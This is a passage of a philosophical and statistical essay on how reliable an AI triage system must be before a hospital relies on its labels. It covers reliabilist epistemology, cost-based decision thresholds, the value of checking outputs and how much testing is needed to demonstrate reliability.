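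Frise's difference-maker problem concerns processes at the threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the window is one month, a system that gets 900 of the month's 1,000 labels right passes, and one that gets 899 right fails. Whether one label is right can therefore determine whether all the beliefs from that process are justified, including the belief in that label. Frise thinks a belief shouldn't become justified just because it happens to be true. Treating the threshold as vague, as Goldman did, doesn't help, because one label could still determine whether the process was definitely reliable.

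This seems a fair complaint about a theory of justification, but any pass mark has the same feature. If the hospital chose its threshold sensibly, it should be roughly indifferent at exactly 90% between relying on the labels and not, so it loses little when one label tips the decision. A single grade matters more when the clinician checks only 50 letters, because it then moves the week's figure by two percentage points.

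The instability problem is more serious for the hospital. It affects only the dynamic accounts, on which a few outputs that the believer has never heard of can make a process close to the threshold reliable, then unreliable, then reliable again. In Frise's example, Maria watches the sun go down and keeps forming the belief that it is still setting. Her belief could be justified one moment, unjustified the next and then justified again, although as far as she can tell nothing relevant has changed.

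A hospital that judged its system by each week's grades would have this trouble even if the system never changed. Suppose that exactly 90% of its labels are right in the long run. In about 38% of weeks, a random sample of 50 letters will contain more than five errors by chance. If the nurse stopped using the labels after each of those weeks and resumed after the next good one, she would keep switching between two ways of working even though the system's reliability had not changed.

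A longer window would make the figure steadier but also slower to fall, and Historical Reliability is the extreme case. The hospital could instead use separate levels, for example by stopping when the figure drops below 88% and resuming only when it reaches 92%. This is a reasonable rule for changing a hospital's routine, but it is harder to use in a theory of justification. It would imply that two nurses who used equally accurate systems differed in justification because one system had recently been worse.

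### Counting what might have happened

So far, reliability has meant how well a process actually performs. Many reliabilists instead measure it over possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The relevant outputs would then include labels for letters the hospital might have received but didn't. This could make reliability depend less on which letters happened to arrive in a particular month.

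In the second half of his paper, Frise argues that counting a process's performance in other possible worlds doesn't remove the temporality problem. Philosophers have proposed different sets of worlds, such as those that fit our general beliefs about our own world, those that would seem the same to us, or those close to ours. Each set includes the actual world, so reliabilists still have to specify the period over which a process's performance there counts. The other worlds have their own pasts and futures, about which we know even less. Frise concludes that all three of his objections still apply.

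Frise accepts that one theory, Juan Comesaña's, avoids the problem of choosing a period. Comesaña understands reliability as the probability that a belief is true given the evidence for it, and takes that probability to hold as a matter of logic, so it can't change over time. But Frise asks how anyone could discover these probabilities. People could look at how often beliefs of that kind have turned out true, but they would need to choose a period to look at. They could instead assume that the probability is high whenever a belief seems justified, but then the theory would match their judgments only because they had fitted it to them, and the match would be no evidence for it. The theory also gives up much of what made reliabilism attractive, because how well a process works in its surroundings would no longer help explain why its outputs are justified.

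Durán treats an algorithm's reliability as a propensity, which raises a similar difficulty. The hospital can't observe a propensity, so it would have to estimate one from graded letters and decide which months' letters to use. Still, Durán's view gives the hospital a reason to prefer some periods to others. Once the supplier installs a new version, the earlier grades are evidence about different software, however many there are. A window that starts at the last known change is therefore less arbitrary than one that starts on the first of the month, though it doesn't help with changes that nobody knows about.

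Tolly (2019), in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, replies that Frise has not given a new reason to reject reliabilism. He argues that on interpretations of Frise's argument that use only plausible premises, reliabilists can answer it by adopting a principled and reasonable period over which to judge reliability. On other interpretations they have no clear answer of that kind, but Tolly considers the premises controversial. He thinks that at best nobody has given a good reason to accept them, and at worst they repeat older disputes about reliabilism.

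Few other reliabilists have taken up the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests finding out whether ordinary people agree about which times matter when they judge a process. They probably would in some cases. For example, weather forecasts have improved over the past twenty years, and hardly anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella would count twenty-year-old forecasts. The hospital's case is harder because the relevant change may have happened only days ago. Even so, Tolly's general position seems more plausible for the hospital than Frise's pessimism, since the hospital needs a reasonable window for one purpose and can revise it later.

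### Labels accepted before the fall

Suppose the nurse accepted a label in month three and came to believe that a patient's letter was routine. In month ten the system's accuracy drops. Is her belief still justified? Frise describes two answers. On the first, a belief is justified at a given time only if the process that formed it is reliable at that time. On the second, only the reliability of the process when it formed the belief matters.

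Under the first answer, with a one-month Proximate window, all 9,000 beliefs from the good months would lose their justification in month ten, which is strange because nothing about those letters or their labels would have changed. This answer also fits poorly with the rest of the theory. As Beddor explains, reliabilists hold that a belief's history determines whether it is justified, and a fault in month ten isn't part of the history that led to a label in month three. Frise uses the first answer for most of his argument, but he thinks the second doesn't solve the problem for reliabilism either, because Maria's successive beliefs about the sunset would still differ in justification.

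The second answer seems better for the hospital, as long as it measures reliability over a short enough window. Combined with Historical Reliability, it would make the beliefs from months ten and eleven permanently justified, even though 30% of them were false.

What the hospital learns later can still matter, because new information can remove the justification a belief had. Such information is called a defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who sees a red vase in good light and believes it is red. A friend then tells her it is a white vase under red lamps. Even if the friend is mistaken, Alice no longer seems justified, although a reliable process produced her belief. Goldman allowed for such cases by adding, roughly, that a belief loses its justification if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up.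 Reading the clinician's grades could be such a process. If so, the nurse could lose her justification without seeing the grades, because she could have looked at them.

Suppose poor grades arrive in month ten and nobody knows when the trouble began. The earlier labels would then be in doubt too. The clinician could regrade a sample of letters from each month, and if the labels up to month nine were 95% correct, they would no longer be in doubt. (Goldman's condition has trouble with cases like this, in which one defeater removes another, as Jack Lyons and Beddor have argued.) The labels from month ten onwards would need rechecking, starting with those of patients still waiting for an appointment.

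### What counts as one process

Reliabilists also have to say which process they are assessing. Conee and Feldman (1998) discuss a man named Smith, who looks out and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. He formed that belief by perception, by vision, and by looking at a tree on a sunny afternoon, and these processes may not be equally reliable. The generality problem is that a single belief comes from many types of process at once, and reliabilism doesn't specify which type's reliability matters.

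The process behind the nurse's belief about one letter might similarly count as accepting a label, accepting an "urgent" label, and accepting a label on a handwritten letter. By the hospital's earlier figures, the first type of process is right 95% of the time and the second 50%.

Several philosophers have looked for a natural way to choose the types. Lyons would define each type by the detailed procedure the mind follows and the conditions that affect it, such as lighting, which makes the types very specific. Others rely on common sense. Martin Jönsson showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. People largely agreed on the verbs they used. Goldman doubts that anyone needs an exact description. In his example, Geraldine regularly sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, and her friend Henry can tell that her technique is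 fairly reliable even if he can't describe it in detail.

Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, raises a further difficulty about how long a single process lasts. He imagines travelling from Michigan to see a friend in New York. His last step completes, at once, a walk from the subway station, a trip from the airport and a journey from Michigan. If he is good at finding his way around Manhattan but bad at getting to the airport on time, the walk is a reliable process and the whole journey isn't. The question of whether his arrival came from a reliable process then has no single answer.

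A belief can likewise be the result of several processes of different lengths. The nurse's process might begin when she reads the label, when the system receives the letter, or when the family doctor examines the patient. Suppose the doctor's letter describes the patient accurately 90% of the time, the system labels accurate letters correctly 95% of the time, and an inaccurate letter always leads to the wrong label. When the letter is accurate, the process from letter to label is right 95% of the time, which is above the hospital's threshold. But the process from patient to label is right only 85.5% of the time, which is below it. The clinician grades the labels by reading the same letters, so her grades would not reveal the doctor's errors. To measure the reliability of the longer process, the hospital would have to find out what happened to the patients.

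Weatherson accepts that describing the last step carefully often solves the problem. Suppose someone believes an astrologer's prediction that Napoleon will win the 2013 American presidential election, and deduces that there will be an election in 2013. The deduction is unreliable when we describe it as a deduction from a belief that an unreliable process produced, even though it looks reliable by itself. Weatherson thinks this solution fails in one special case, where a person uses a device's own readings to conclude that the device is accurate.

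Weatherson asks where a single use of a process begins, while Frise asks which uses of it count. Frise also denies that the temporality problem is just the generality problem again. The hospital could decide that the relevant process is accepting an "urgent" label and still not know whether to count this month's labels or the whole year's. If the two problems were the same, he adds, reliabilists would need process types with dates in them, such as vision between 2000 and 2034, which nobody uses in ordinary life.

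### Reliable for some inputs

Reliabilists have a special reason to limit the cases they count when they judge AI systems. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) argues that virtually every machine learning system is unreliable over all possible inputs. An image classifier, for example, could receive any arrangement of pixels, and most arrangements look like static. It may also fail on realistic pictures. Buijsman cites tests by Alcorn and colleagues (2019) of a model that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses, taking an overturned school bus for a snowplough and a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute.

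Buijsman nevertheless thinks that people can get justified beliefs from such systems, because they do well on the inputs people normally give them. If that is right, reliabilists shouldn't count every possible input. Alternatively, one could keep all the inputs and describe the process more narrowly, for example as accepting the model's output for an upright vehicle. Buijsman rejects this for someone who sees only the output, because that person's thinking is the same whether the bus is upright or overturned, and most solutions to the generality problem distinguish processes by the believer's thinking.

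A description of the process could instead include every factor that affects accuracy, as James Beebe proposed. But it might then become so narrow that it covered only correct outputs or only incorrect ones. Someone who multiplies two numbers by adding them will get 2 × 2 right. If "adding to multiply 2 by 2" counted as its own process, it would be perfectly reliable, and the person would be justified in believing the answer even though the method gave the right result by coincidence.

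Buijsman proposes counting only cases where the inputs are similar to the actual input and the beliefs have similar content. He illustrates the similarity of inputs with gender classifiers. One was about 99% accurate on the faces of white men, while the worst accuracy for another group was 65.3%. When such a system classifies a white man's face, its performance on similar faces counts, so the user may be justified in believing the result. The relevant accuracy is much lower when it classifies a Black woman's face. He adds that the system's success must not be accidental, and he links this to how its designers trained it, but he leaves a full account for later work.

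The limit on content exists because a classifier may recognise teapots well and printers badly. Buijsman would count the cases in which the system gives the label in question or should have given it. Of the hospital's 2,000 letters over two months, 195 were marked "urgent" or really were urgent, and the system got 95 of these right (49%). For "routine", it got 1,805 of 1,905 right (about 95%).

That second figure seems wrong for the nurse's purpose. The earlier calculation showed that a "routine" label is right 99.7% of the time. The lower figure includes 95 routine letters that the system marked "urgent", and those false alarms give her no reason to doubt a "routine" label. Missed cases matter when the hospital decides whether to use the system, but when judging a belief about one letter, it seems better to count only letters with the same label.

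The limit on inputs has a more basic difficulty, which is that "similar" needs a measure. Buijsman mentions one from the machine learning literature. If $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs described by features such as age and income, the distance between them is

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the typical spread of feature $k$, calculated as the median distance from the median. Dividing by the spread prevents income, which varies by thousands, from swamping age, which varies by tens.

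Suppose the hospital described each letter by the patient's age, with a spread of 10 years, and by the letter's length, with a spread of 100 words. A letter about a patient 20 years older would be at a distance of 2, and so would a letter about a patient of the same age that was 200 words longer. Whether those letters are equally similar depends on what causes the system's errors. If it mostly goes wrong on long letters, for example, length should count for more than age. The formula doesn't determine how much each feature should count or how large a distance is too large, so the hospital would have to decide both. Someone who chose the features after seeing the errors could make almost any system look reliable.

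Buijsman recognises part of this danger. He says the range must be reasonably large, and that nobody should choose it by looking for cases the system gets right. He would also count only plausible variations, so a face may have a different nose but not a third eye. These restrictions are sensible, but they still leave the hospital a good deal of choice. It could reduce that choice by deciding which groups of letters to assess before grading any of them.

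Counting only similar inputs also doesn't protect against some kinds of drift. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, a sudden purchase of garden equipment was a useful sign of card fraud. When the pandemic began, honest customers started making the same purchases. Machine learning researchers call this kind of change in the world concept drift. A purchase in January 2020 could be almost identical to one in April, so a record based on similar inputs would count both. Buijsman uses the example to show that a model can be reliable for a while and then become highly unreliable, but he leaves open how long a period to count.

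The hospital therefore has to limit both the cases and the period it counts, but each limit leaves fewer graded letters and so makes the other harder to keep. Suppose one clinic sends a tenth of the letters and 5% of its letters are urgent. The weekly sample of 50 will contain about five letters from that clinic, and an urgent one only about once a month. The hospital would need about 80 weeks to collect 20 graded urgent letters from the clinic, and by then the oldest might predate a change that made the system worse.

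## Working out the threshold from the costs of error

The hospital can choose between 90% and 85% by comparing what it gains from a right label with what it loses from a wrong one. Suppose that acting on a correct output gains $b$, acting on a wrong one loses $c$, and not acting gains and loses nothing. If the output is right with probability $p$, acting on it is worth $pb - (1-p)c$ on average. That is more than zero when

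$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from a wrong output to the gain from a right one. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, which is also Goldman's lower limit. A threshold of 90% makes sense if the loss is nine times the gain, and 85% if it is between five and six times the gain.

This rule can produce the thresholds of 2% and 98% assumed earlier for the two labels. Suppose an unnecessary early appointment wastes 20 minutes of a clinician's time, and making an urgent patient wait is 49 times as bad, equivalent to losing 980 minutes. When the nurse acts on an "urgent" label, she gains 980 minutes if it is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, so the threshold is 20/1,000, or 2%. When she acts on a "routine" label, she gains 20 minutes if it is right and loses 980 if it is wrong, so the threshold is 980/1,000, or 98%. The system meets both thresholds,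 since its "urgent" labels are right half the time and its "routine" labels 99.7% of the time.

In medicine, this is called the treatment threshold. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in 1975 to work out how likely a disease must be before a doctor treats it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's formula as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This equals $H/(B+H)$, the same rule with different letters. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of doctors who may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for suspected lung cancer.

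Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the rule in reverse, choosing a threshold first and then setting the penalty for a mistake to match. They propose telling a language model to answer a test question only if it is more than $t$ confident, and scoring the test so that this is the best policy. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, which is 9 points for a 90% threshold. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing was always worthwhile. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. An earlier attempt had failed to make models behave differently at different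 thresholds.

### Paying for a check

The nurse doesn't have to choose between accepting a label and ignoring it, because somebody could reread the letter. Suppose a check costs $k$ and catches every error, and let $c$ now be the difference between an error that gets through and one that the check catches. Skipping the check risks an average loss of $(1-p)c$, so skipping it pays only when

$$p > 1 - \frac{k}{c}$$

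A "routine" label is wrong 5 times in 1,810, or once in 362, so somebody would have to check 362 such letters on average to find one error. Skipping the checks saves time only if a missed urgent letter wastes less time than 362 checks take. At 2 minutes a check, they take 724 minutes. The hospital counts a missed urgent letter as a loss of 980 minutes, so it should check every "routine" label, even though those labels easily pass the first test. At 3 minutes a check, the total would be 1,086 minutes and the hospital should skip the checks. For "urgent" labels, two checks find one false alarm on average. Those two checks take 4 or 6 minutes and save 20, so checking is worthwhile in both cases.

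Together, the two rules let a person choose between ignoring an output, checking it and acting on it unchecked. If $b$ is 10, $c$ is 90 and $k$ is 2, it is best to ignore outputs that are less than 20% likely to be right ($k/b$), act on those above 97.8% ($1 - k/c$) and check everything in between. Without the option of a check, the threshold for acting would have been 90%, so when $k$ is small, being able to check raises the reliability a system needs before anyone should act on its outputs unchecked. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two such thresholds for doctors deciding whether to withhold treatment, run a test or treat straight away. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policy for checking AI reasoning has the same form when an unreliable check that takes few resources comes before a reliable one that takes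 many.

Checking an output often takes a long time. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that an expert who reviews every AI draft can work at most about 3.7 times as fast as one without AI, even if the drafts are perfect and instant. In the hospital, rereading a letter probably takes almost as long as sorting it by hand, so the system saves the nurse very little time if she has to reread every letter.

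### Checks that miss errors

A tired clinician will overlook some mistakes. If a check misses a share $m$ of them, it prevents an average loss of only $(1-m)(1-p)c$, and skipping it pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{k}{(1-m)\,c}$$

A clinician who misses 30% of errors has to reread about 517 "routine" letters to catch one. At 2 minutes each, this takes 1,034 minutes, which outweighs the harm of a missed urgent letter, so the hospital should now skip the check.

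Checkers can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) considers software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements. The residual error rate $r$ is the share of figures that are wrong after review, whether the reviewer missed the error or introduced it. Lonkar shows that review is worthwhile only when $p < 1 - r - k/c$. If the software misreads one figure in 362 but one in 200 is wrong after a clerk's review, the review has made the records worse and isn't worth doing even if it is free. Lonkar concludes that no single threshold suits every field of a document. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't measure how often reviewers make such mistakes.

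*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows that higher stakes don't always justify more checking. Suppose an output is 90% likely to be correct and a correct one gains 10. A check costs 2 and misses a fifth of errors. If a wrong output costs less than 25, it is best to act without checking. Between 25 and 350, it is best to check. Above 350, the errors that the check misses are too costly, and it is better not to act. If the check caught every error, there would be no upper limit.

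In Lijo's model, the longer a person looks for an error, the more likely they are to find it. He supposes that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and letting one through is as bad as losing 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the system is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, a worker who knows how often the system is wrong and checks for the best length of time lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, whether the system is wrong 2% of the time or 30%. A better system therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%.

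Lijo also tested whether an AI reviewer would follow a rule like this. He asked a Claude model to check short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and told it that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and an error that escaped wasted 10 hours. Checking all nine figures then saves time on average if more than 4.5% of the briefs (27 minutes/600 minutes) contain an error. When he truthfully told the model that 2% of briefs contained an error, it checked nothing in about three quarters of its reviews. At 5% it checked every figure in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it always did.

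He then told the model that 3% of the briefs were wrong when the true share was 30%. It checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. When it was told the true share, no briefs went out with an error. For each brief, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking but lost 135 minutes to errors. This was one model with the costs written into its prompt, so it is weak evidence about human reviewers. It shows, though, that someone can apply the rule correctly and still do badly if their value for $p$ is wrong.

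### Who should set the threshold

Both rules require somebody to judge how bad each error is, which is partly a moral question. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists face this question whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

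Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived it in 2000, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits her and others with recognising that choices of method in statistical testing can affect public policy. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes Douglas's point that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. The hospital's clinician makes this kind of choice when she grades a letter that could reasonably be called urgent or routine. If she calls it urgent, she may record a serious error by the system that she might not record if she called it routine.

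Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a test makes it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. That may be enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the declaration can't suit both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability and let each decide.

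A label of "urgent" or "routine" has the fault that Jeffrey described, because somebody has already chosen one cut-off for every reader. If the system instead gave a letter a 3% chance of being urgent, the nurse could offer an early appointment while the administrator counted the letter as routine. The clinician could also check the most doubtful letters first. *The Checking Problem* (2026) observes that reviewers often work this way, and that a tool that reports no confidence gives them nothing to sort by. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) refines the idea for a reviewer with limited time, who should take the cases where review is expected to save the most. That reviewer might check a letter with a small chance of a terrible error before one with a large chance of a trivial error.

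Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that to report that a hypothesis has probability $p$ is to accept another hypothesis, namely that its probability is $p$. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis either, but he called the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them probabilities. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

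Jeffrey seems right that the hospital's system should report probabilities. But Rudner's objection has some force, because somebody must still decide whether the evidence is good enough to treat "3%" as accurate. If 6% of the letters with that score are urgent, the nurse will miss twice as many urgent letters in that group as she expects.

### Tasks with many steps

Suppose the hospital lets the system book appointments itself, which takes 50 steps, and a mistake in any step spoils the booking. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the steps are independent, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. To complete a share $\theta$ of the tasks, the system therefore needs a reliability per step of

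$$p = \theta^{1/n}$$

| Number of steps | Tasks completed at 99% per step | Reliability per step needed to complete 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.95% |
| 50 | 61% | 99.79% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.89% |

A system that is right 99% of the time at each step would therefore spoil about two bookings in five. To get 90% of bookings right, it must cut its errors from one step in 100 to about one in 475.

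Before a voice assistant acts on an instruction, it has to establish whether someone was talking to it, who that was and what they said. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) calculates that if it is 95% confident of each, it should be only about 86% confident of all three. Asking the speaker to confirm always settles what the right action is, but takes away 0.3 times the benefit of a correct action. The assistant should therefore act without asking only if a wrong action would do no more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a correct one would do good. Playing a song might meet that condition, but sending money hardly would.

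This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If the system's errors all occurred in the same 1% of bookings, the other 99% would go through without a mistake, however many steps they took. Measured success on long tasks is therefore better evidence than an estimate made by multiplying the reliability of each step. Checks along the way also reduce the effect of errors. If a check after each step corrected 80% of the mistakes, a system with 99% reliability per step would complete about 90% of its 50-step bookings.

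### Better than whoever would otherwise do it

The thresholds so far are absolute, because they don't depend on how well anyone else would do the job. Many people would instead ask whether the system is better than whoever would otherwise do the job. If the nurse used to sort the letters by hand and missed 8 urgent ones in every 100, a system that misses 5 is an improvement. It passes this comparative standard even if the costs of error mean somebody should still check its "routine" labels.

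The system can also be worse than the nurse and still worth using. Suppose she missed only 2 urgent letters in every 100, raised as many false alarms as the system does, and took 2 minutes to sort each letter. The hospital receives 50 urgent letters a month, so the system would miss 1.5 more of them a month than she would. At 980 minutes each, those extra misses count as 1,470 minutes, which is less than the 2,000 minutes of sorting the system saves her. The system would be worth using unless a missed letter counted as more than about 1,333 minutes.

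Lijo does the same calculation for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen to be just beyond what GPT-4 did well. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes, but the share of wrong answers rose by 24.5 percentage points, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade-off.

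The best choice may be to combine the person and the system. In a model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker who finds an error in the AI's output redoes the task. With their illustrative figures, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker alone 75%. If the worker catches half of the AI's errors, the two together succeed about 78% of the time, and they do better than the worker alone as long as the worker catches more than 38% of the errors. (The model assumes that the worker never rejects a correct output.)

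The comparative standard seems right for deciding whether to install a system, since the hospital has to sort its letters somehow. But under that standard, a system passes if it does as well as the current method, even if the current method is poor. Once the system is running, the nurse has to decide whether to check a label, and the absolute threshold is a better guide for that decision.

### Objections to calculating it

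People rarely know the costs of error. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties should ideally reflect real harms, but that this is impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* notes that people can often say only that a mistake would be "hard to undo". Djulbegovic and colleagues report that even doctors haven't used the threshold model widely, because its thresholds often looked implausibly far from those they used in practice.

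A rough range is often enough, though. Suppose the hospital knows only that a missed urgent letter is between 20 and 100 times as bad as a wasted early appointment. Under the first rule, the threshold for "routine" labels is then between 95.2% and 99%, and the system passes throughout that range. Whether to check the labels is still unclear, because a missed letter could be as bad as losing anywhere from 400 to 2,000 minutes of a clinician's time, and checking becomes worthwhile at 724. To decide, the hospital needs only to judge whether a missed letter is worse than losing about 12 hours of a clinician's time, which is much easier than giving an exact figure. It could also plan for the worst case, as the statistician Abraham Wald proposed. Jeffrey considered that too cautious as a general rule but sensible in some circumstances, which nobody had yet specified.

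A more serious difficulty is that errors may harm people who had no say in the threshold. The nurse may never hear what happened to a patient whose letter she wrongly treated as routine, but she will hear about it if she fills the early appointments with routine cases. Huang and colleagues show that a rational worker can rely on AI in ways that harm the institution. In their illustrative figures, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. Suppose the effort of doing the task by hand counts as a loss of 2.5 for the worker and 0.75 for the institution. If the worker hands the task to the AI without checking the output, the chance of success falls from 75% to 65%. The worker loses 1.4 from the extra failures but saves 2.5 in effort, while the institution loses 2.6 and saves only 0.75.

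The hospital can partly fix this by setting the threshold itself and including patients' losses, rather than leaving it to the nurse. Patients also disagree about how bad each outcome is. In the version by Djulbegovic and colleagues, a patient who minds a treatment's harms three times as much as another has a threshold three times as high for accepting it. A hospital with one rule for 1,000 letters can't follow each patient's preferences. The formula also just adds the losses together, so it can't settle whether saving many people a little time justifies serious harm to a few.

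Finally, when many people use the same system, its errors can affect all of them at once, a complication Lonkar mentions under the name of correlated errors. Suppose 100 hospitals use the system and each misses 30 urgent letters a year, or 3,000 in all, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes the system label every letter "routine" for a month. Such an update would add about 5,000 missed letters, but at a 1% chance that averages only about 50 a year, so the expected number of errors would hardly change. A hospital that misses two or three letters a month can usually fit those patients in once it finds them. If all 100 hospitals had to find early appointments for 50 extra patients each, many of those patients would wait much longer, and the cost of each missed letter would be higher than the figure used in the formula.

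Shared errors also weaken checks. If the hospital used a second copy of the same system to check the first, the second might miss 90% of the errors, because both copies would misread the same letters. The hospital would then have to check about 3,620 "routine" labels to catch one mistake, ten times as many as with a perfect checker.

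## How much testing a threshold requires, and how old the results may be

The hospital can calculate how reliable its system must be from the consequences of errors, but it has to grade letters to find out how reliable the system is. At 50 letters a week, the hospital would need more than a year to demonstrate very high reliability, and the system may have changed by then.

### Runs without an error

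The best result the clinician can get is no errors at all. If a system gets a share $q$ of its outputs wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance that $n$ outputs in a row are right is $(1-q)^n$. A high error rate makes a long faultless run unlikely, so such a run is evidence against high error rates. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

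$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation has never caused some complication. If none of 100 patients had the complication, its rate could still be as high as 3%.

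Solving the same equation for $n$ gives the number of faultless outputs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that reliability is at least $R$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}$$

| Reliability to demonstrate | Faultless outputs needed | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1 week |
| 98% | 149 | 3 weeks |
| 99% | 299 | 6 weeks |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 60 weeks |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 11½ years |

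The last row applies to terrible mistakes. To show that they occur in fewer than one letter in 10,000, a hospital would have to grade letters for over eleven years without finding such a mistake.

A hospital that uses this test will pass a system below the threshold at most 5% of the time. It will also fail many good systems, since one that is right 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 letters without an error. The hospital could allow one error in 473 letters, or two in 628, and still demonstrate 99% reliability. But it must choose the number of letters in advance, because if it started again after every error, even a poor system would eventually have a long enough run without one.

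The clinician's own mistakes also limit what she can demonstrate. If she mislabels one letter in 200, a perfect system would appear to make about 15 errors in 2,995 letters, so practically no system could pass the test for 99.9%.

### When there have been errors

Most systems make some errors during a test, and the hospital then needs an estimate with a margin. If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen outputs is right, the 95% margin is about

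$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on either side. With 95% right out of 200, which is four weeks of grading, the margin is three percentage points, so the system's reliability is probably between 92% and 98%. That is enough to conclude that it meets a 90% threshold. With 95% right out of 50, the margin is six points and the hospital can't be sure. Halving the margin takes four times as many letters, and a margin of one point would take about 1,825, or 36 weeks.

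These margins are too wide to settle one of the decisions in the last section. If checking a "routine" label took 3 minutes, the hospital should skip the check as long as fewer than one such label in 327 was wrong. The true rate was one in 362. The clinician grades about 45 "routine" labels a week, so she would need around 35 years of grades to have even a 50% chance of showing that the rate is below the limit.

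The decision hardly matters when the two figures are so close. Skipping the check would lose an average of 2.7 minutes a label and the check takes 3, so a wrong choice would lose the hospital only a few hours a month. Small samples are much better at detecting large shortfalls, which also do the most harm.

### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers who write software for aircraft faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed, which would take over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of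 the failure rate.

Programmers usually fix each fault they find, so a program tends to improve during testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this improvement, using data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

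*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why continued testing improves reliability less and less. The faults that cause the most failures show up first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

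They also give a simple formula for someone who starts with no idea how reliable a program is. If it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 faultless letters, the hospital's system would therefore have an even chance of getting the next 1,000 right, and a one in eleven chance of getting the next 10,000 right. If the supplier then repaired a fault, the repair might introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

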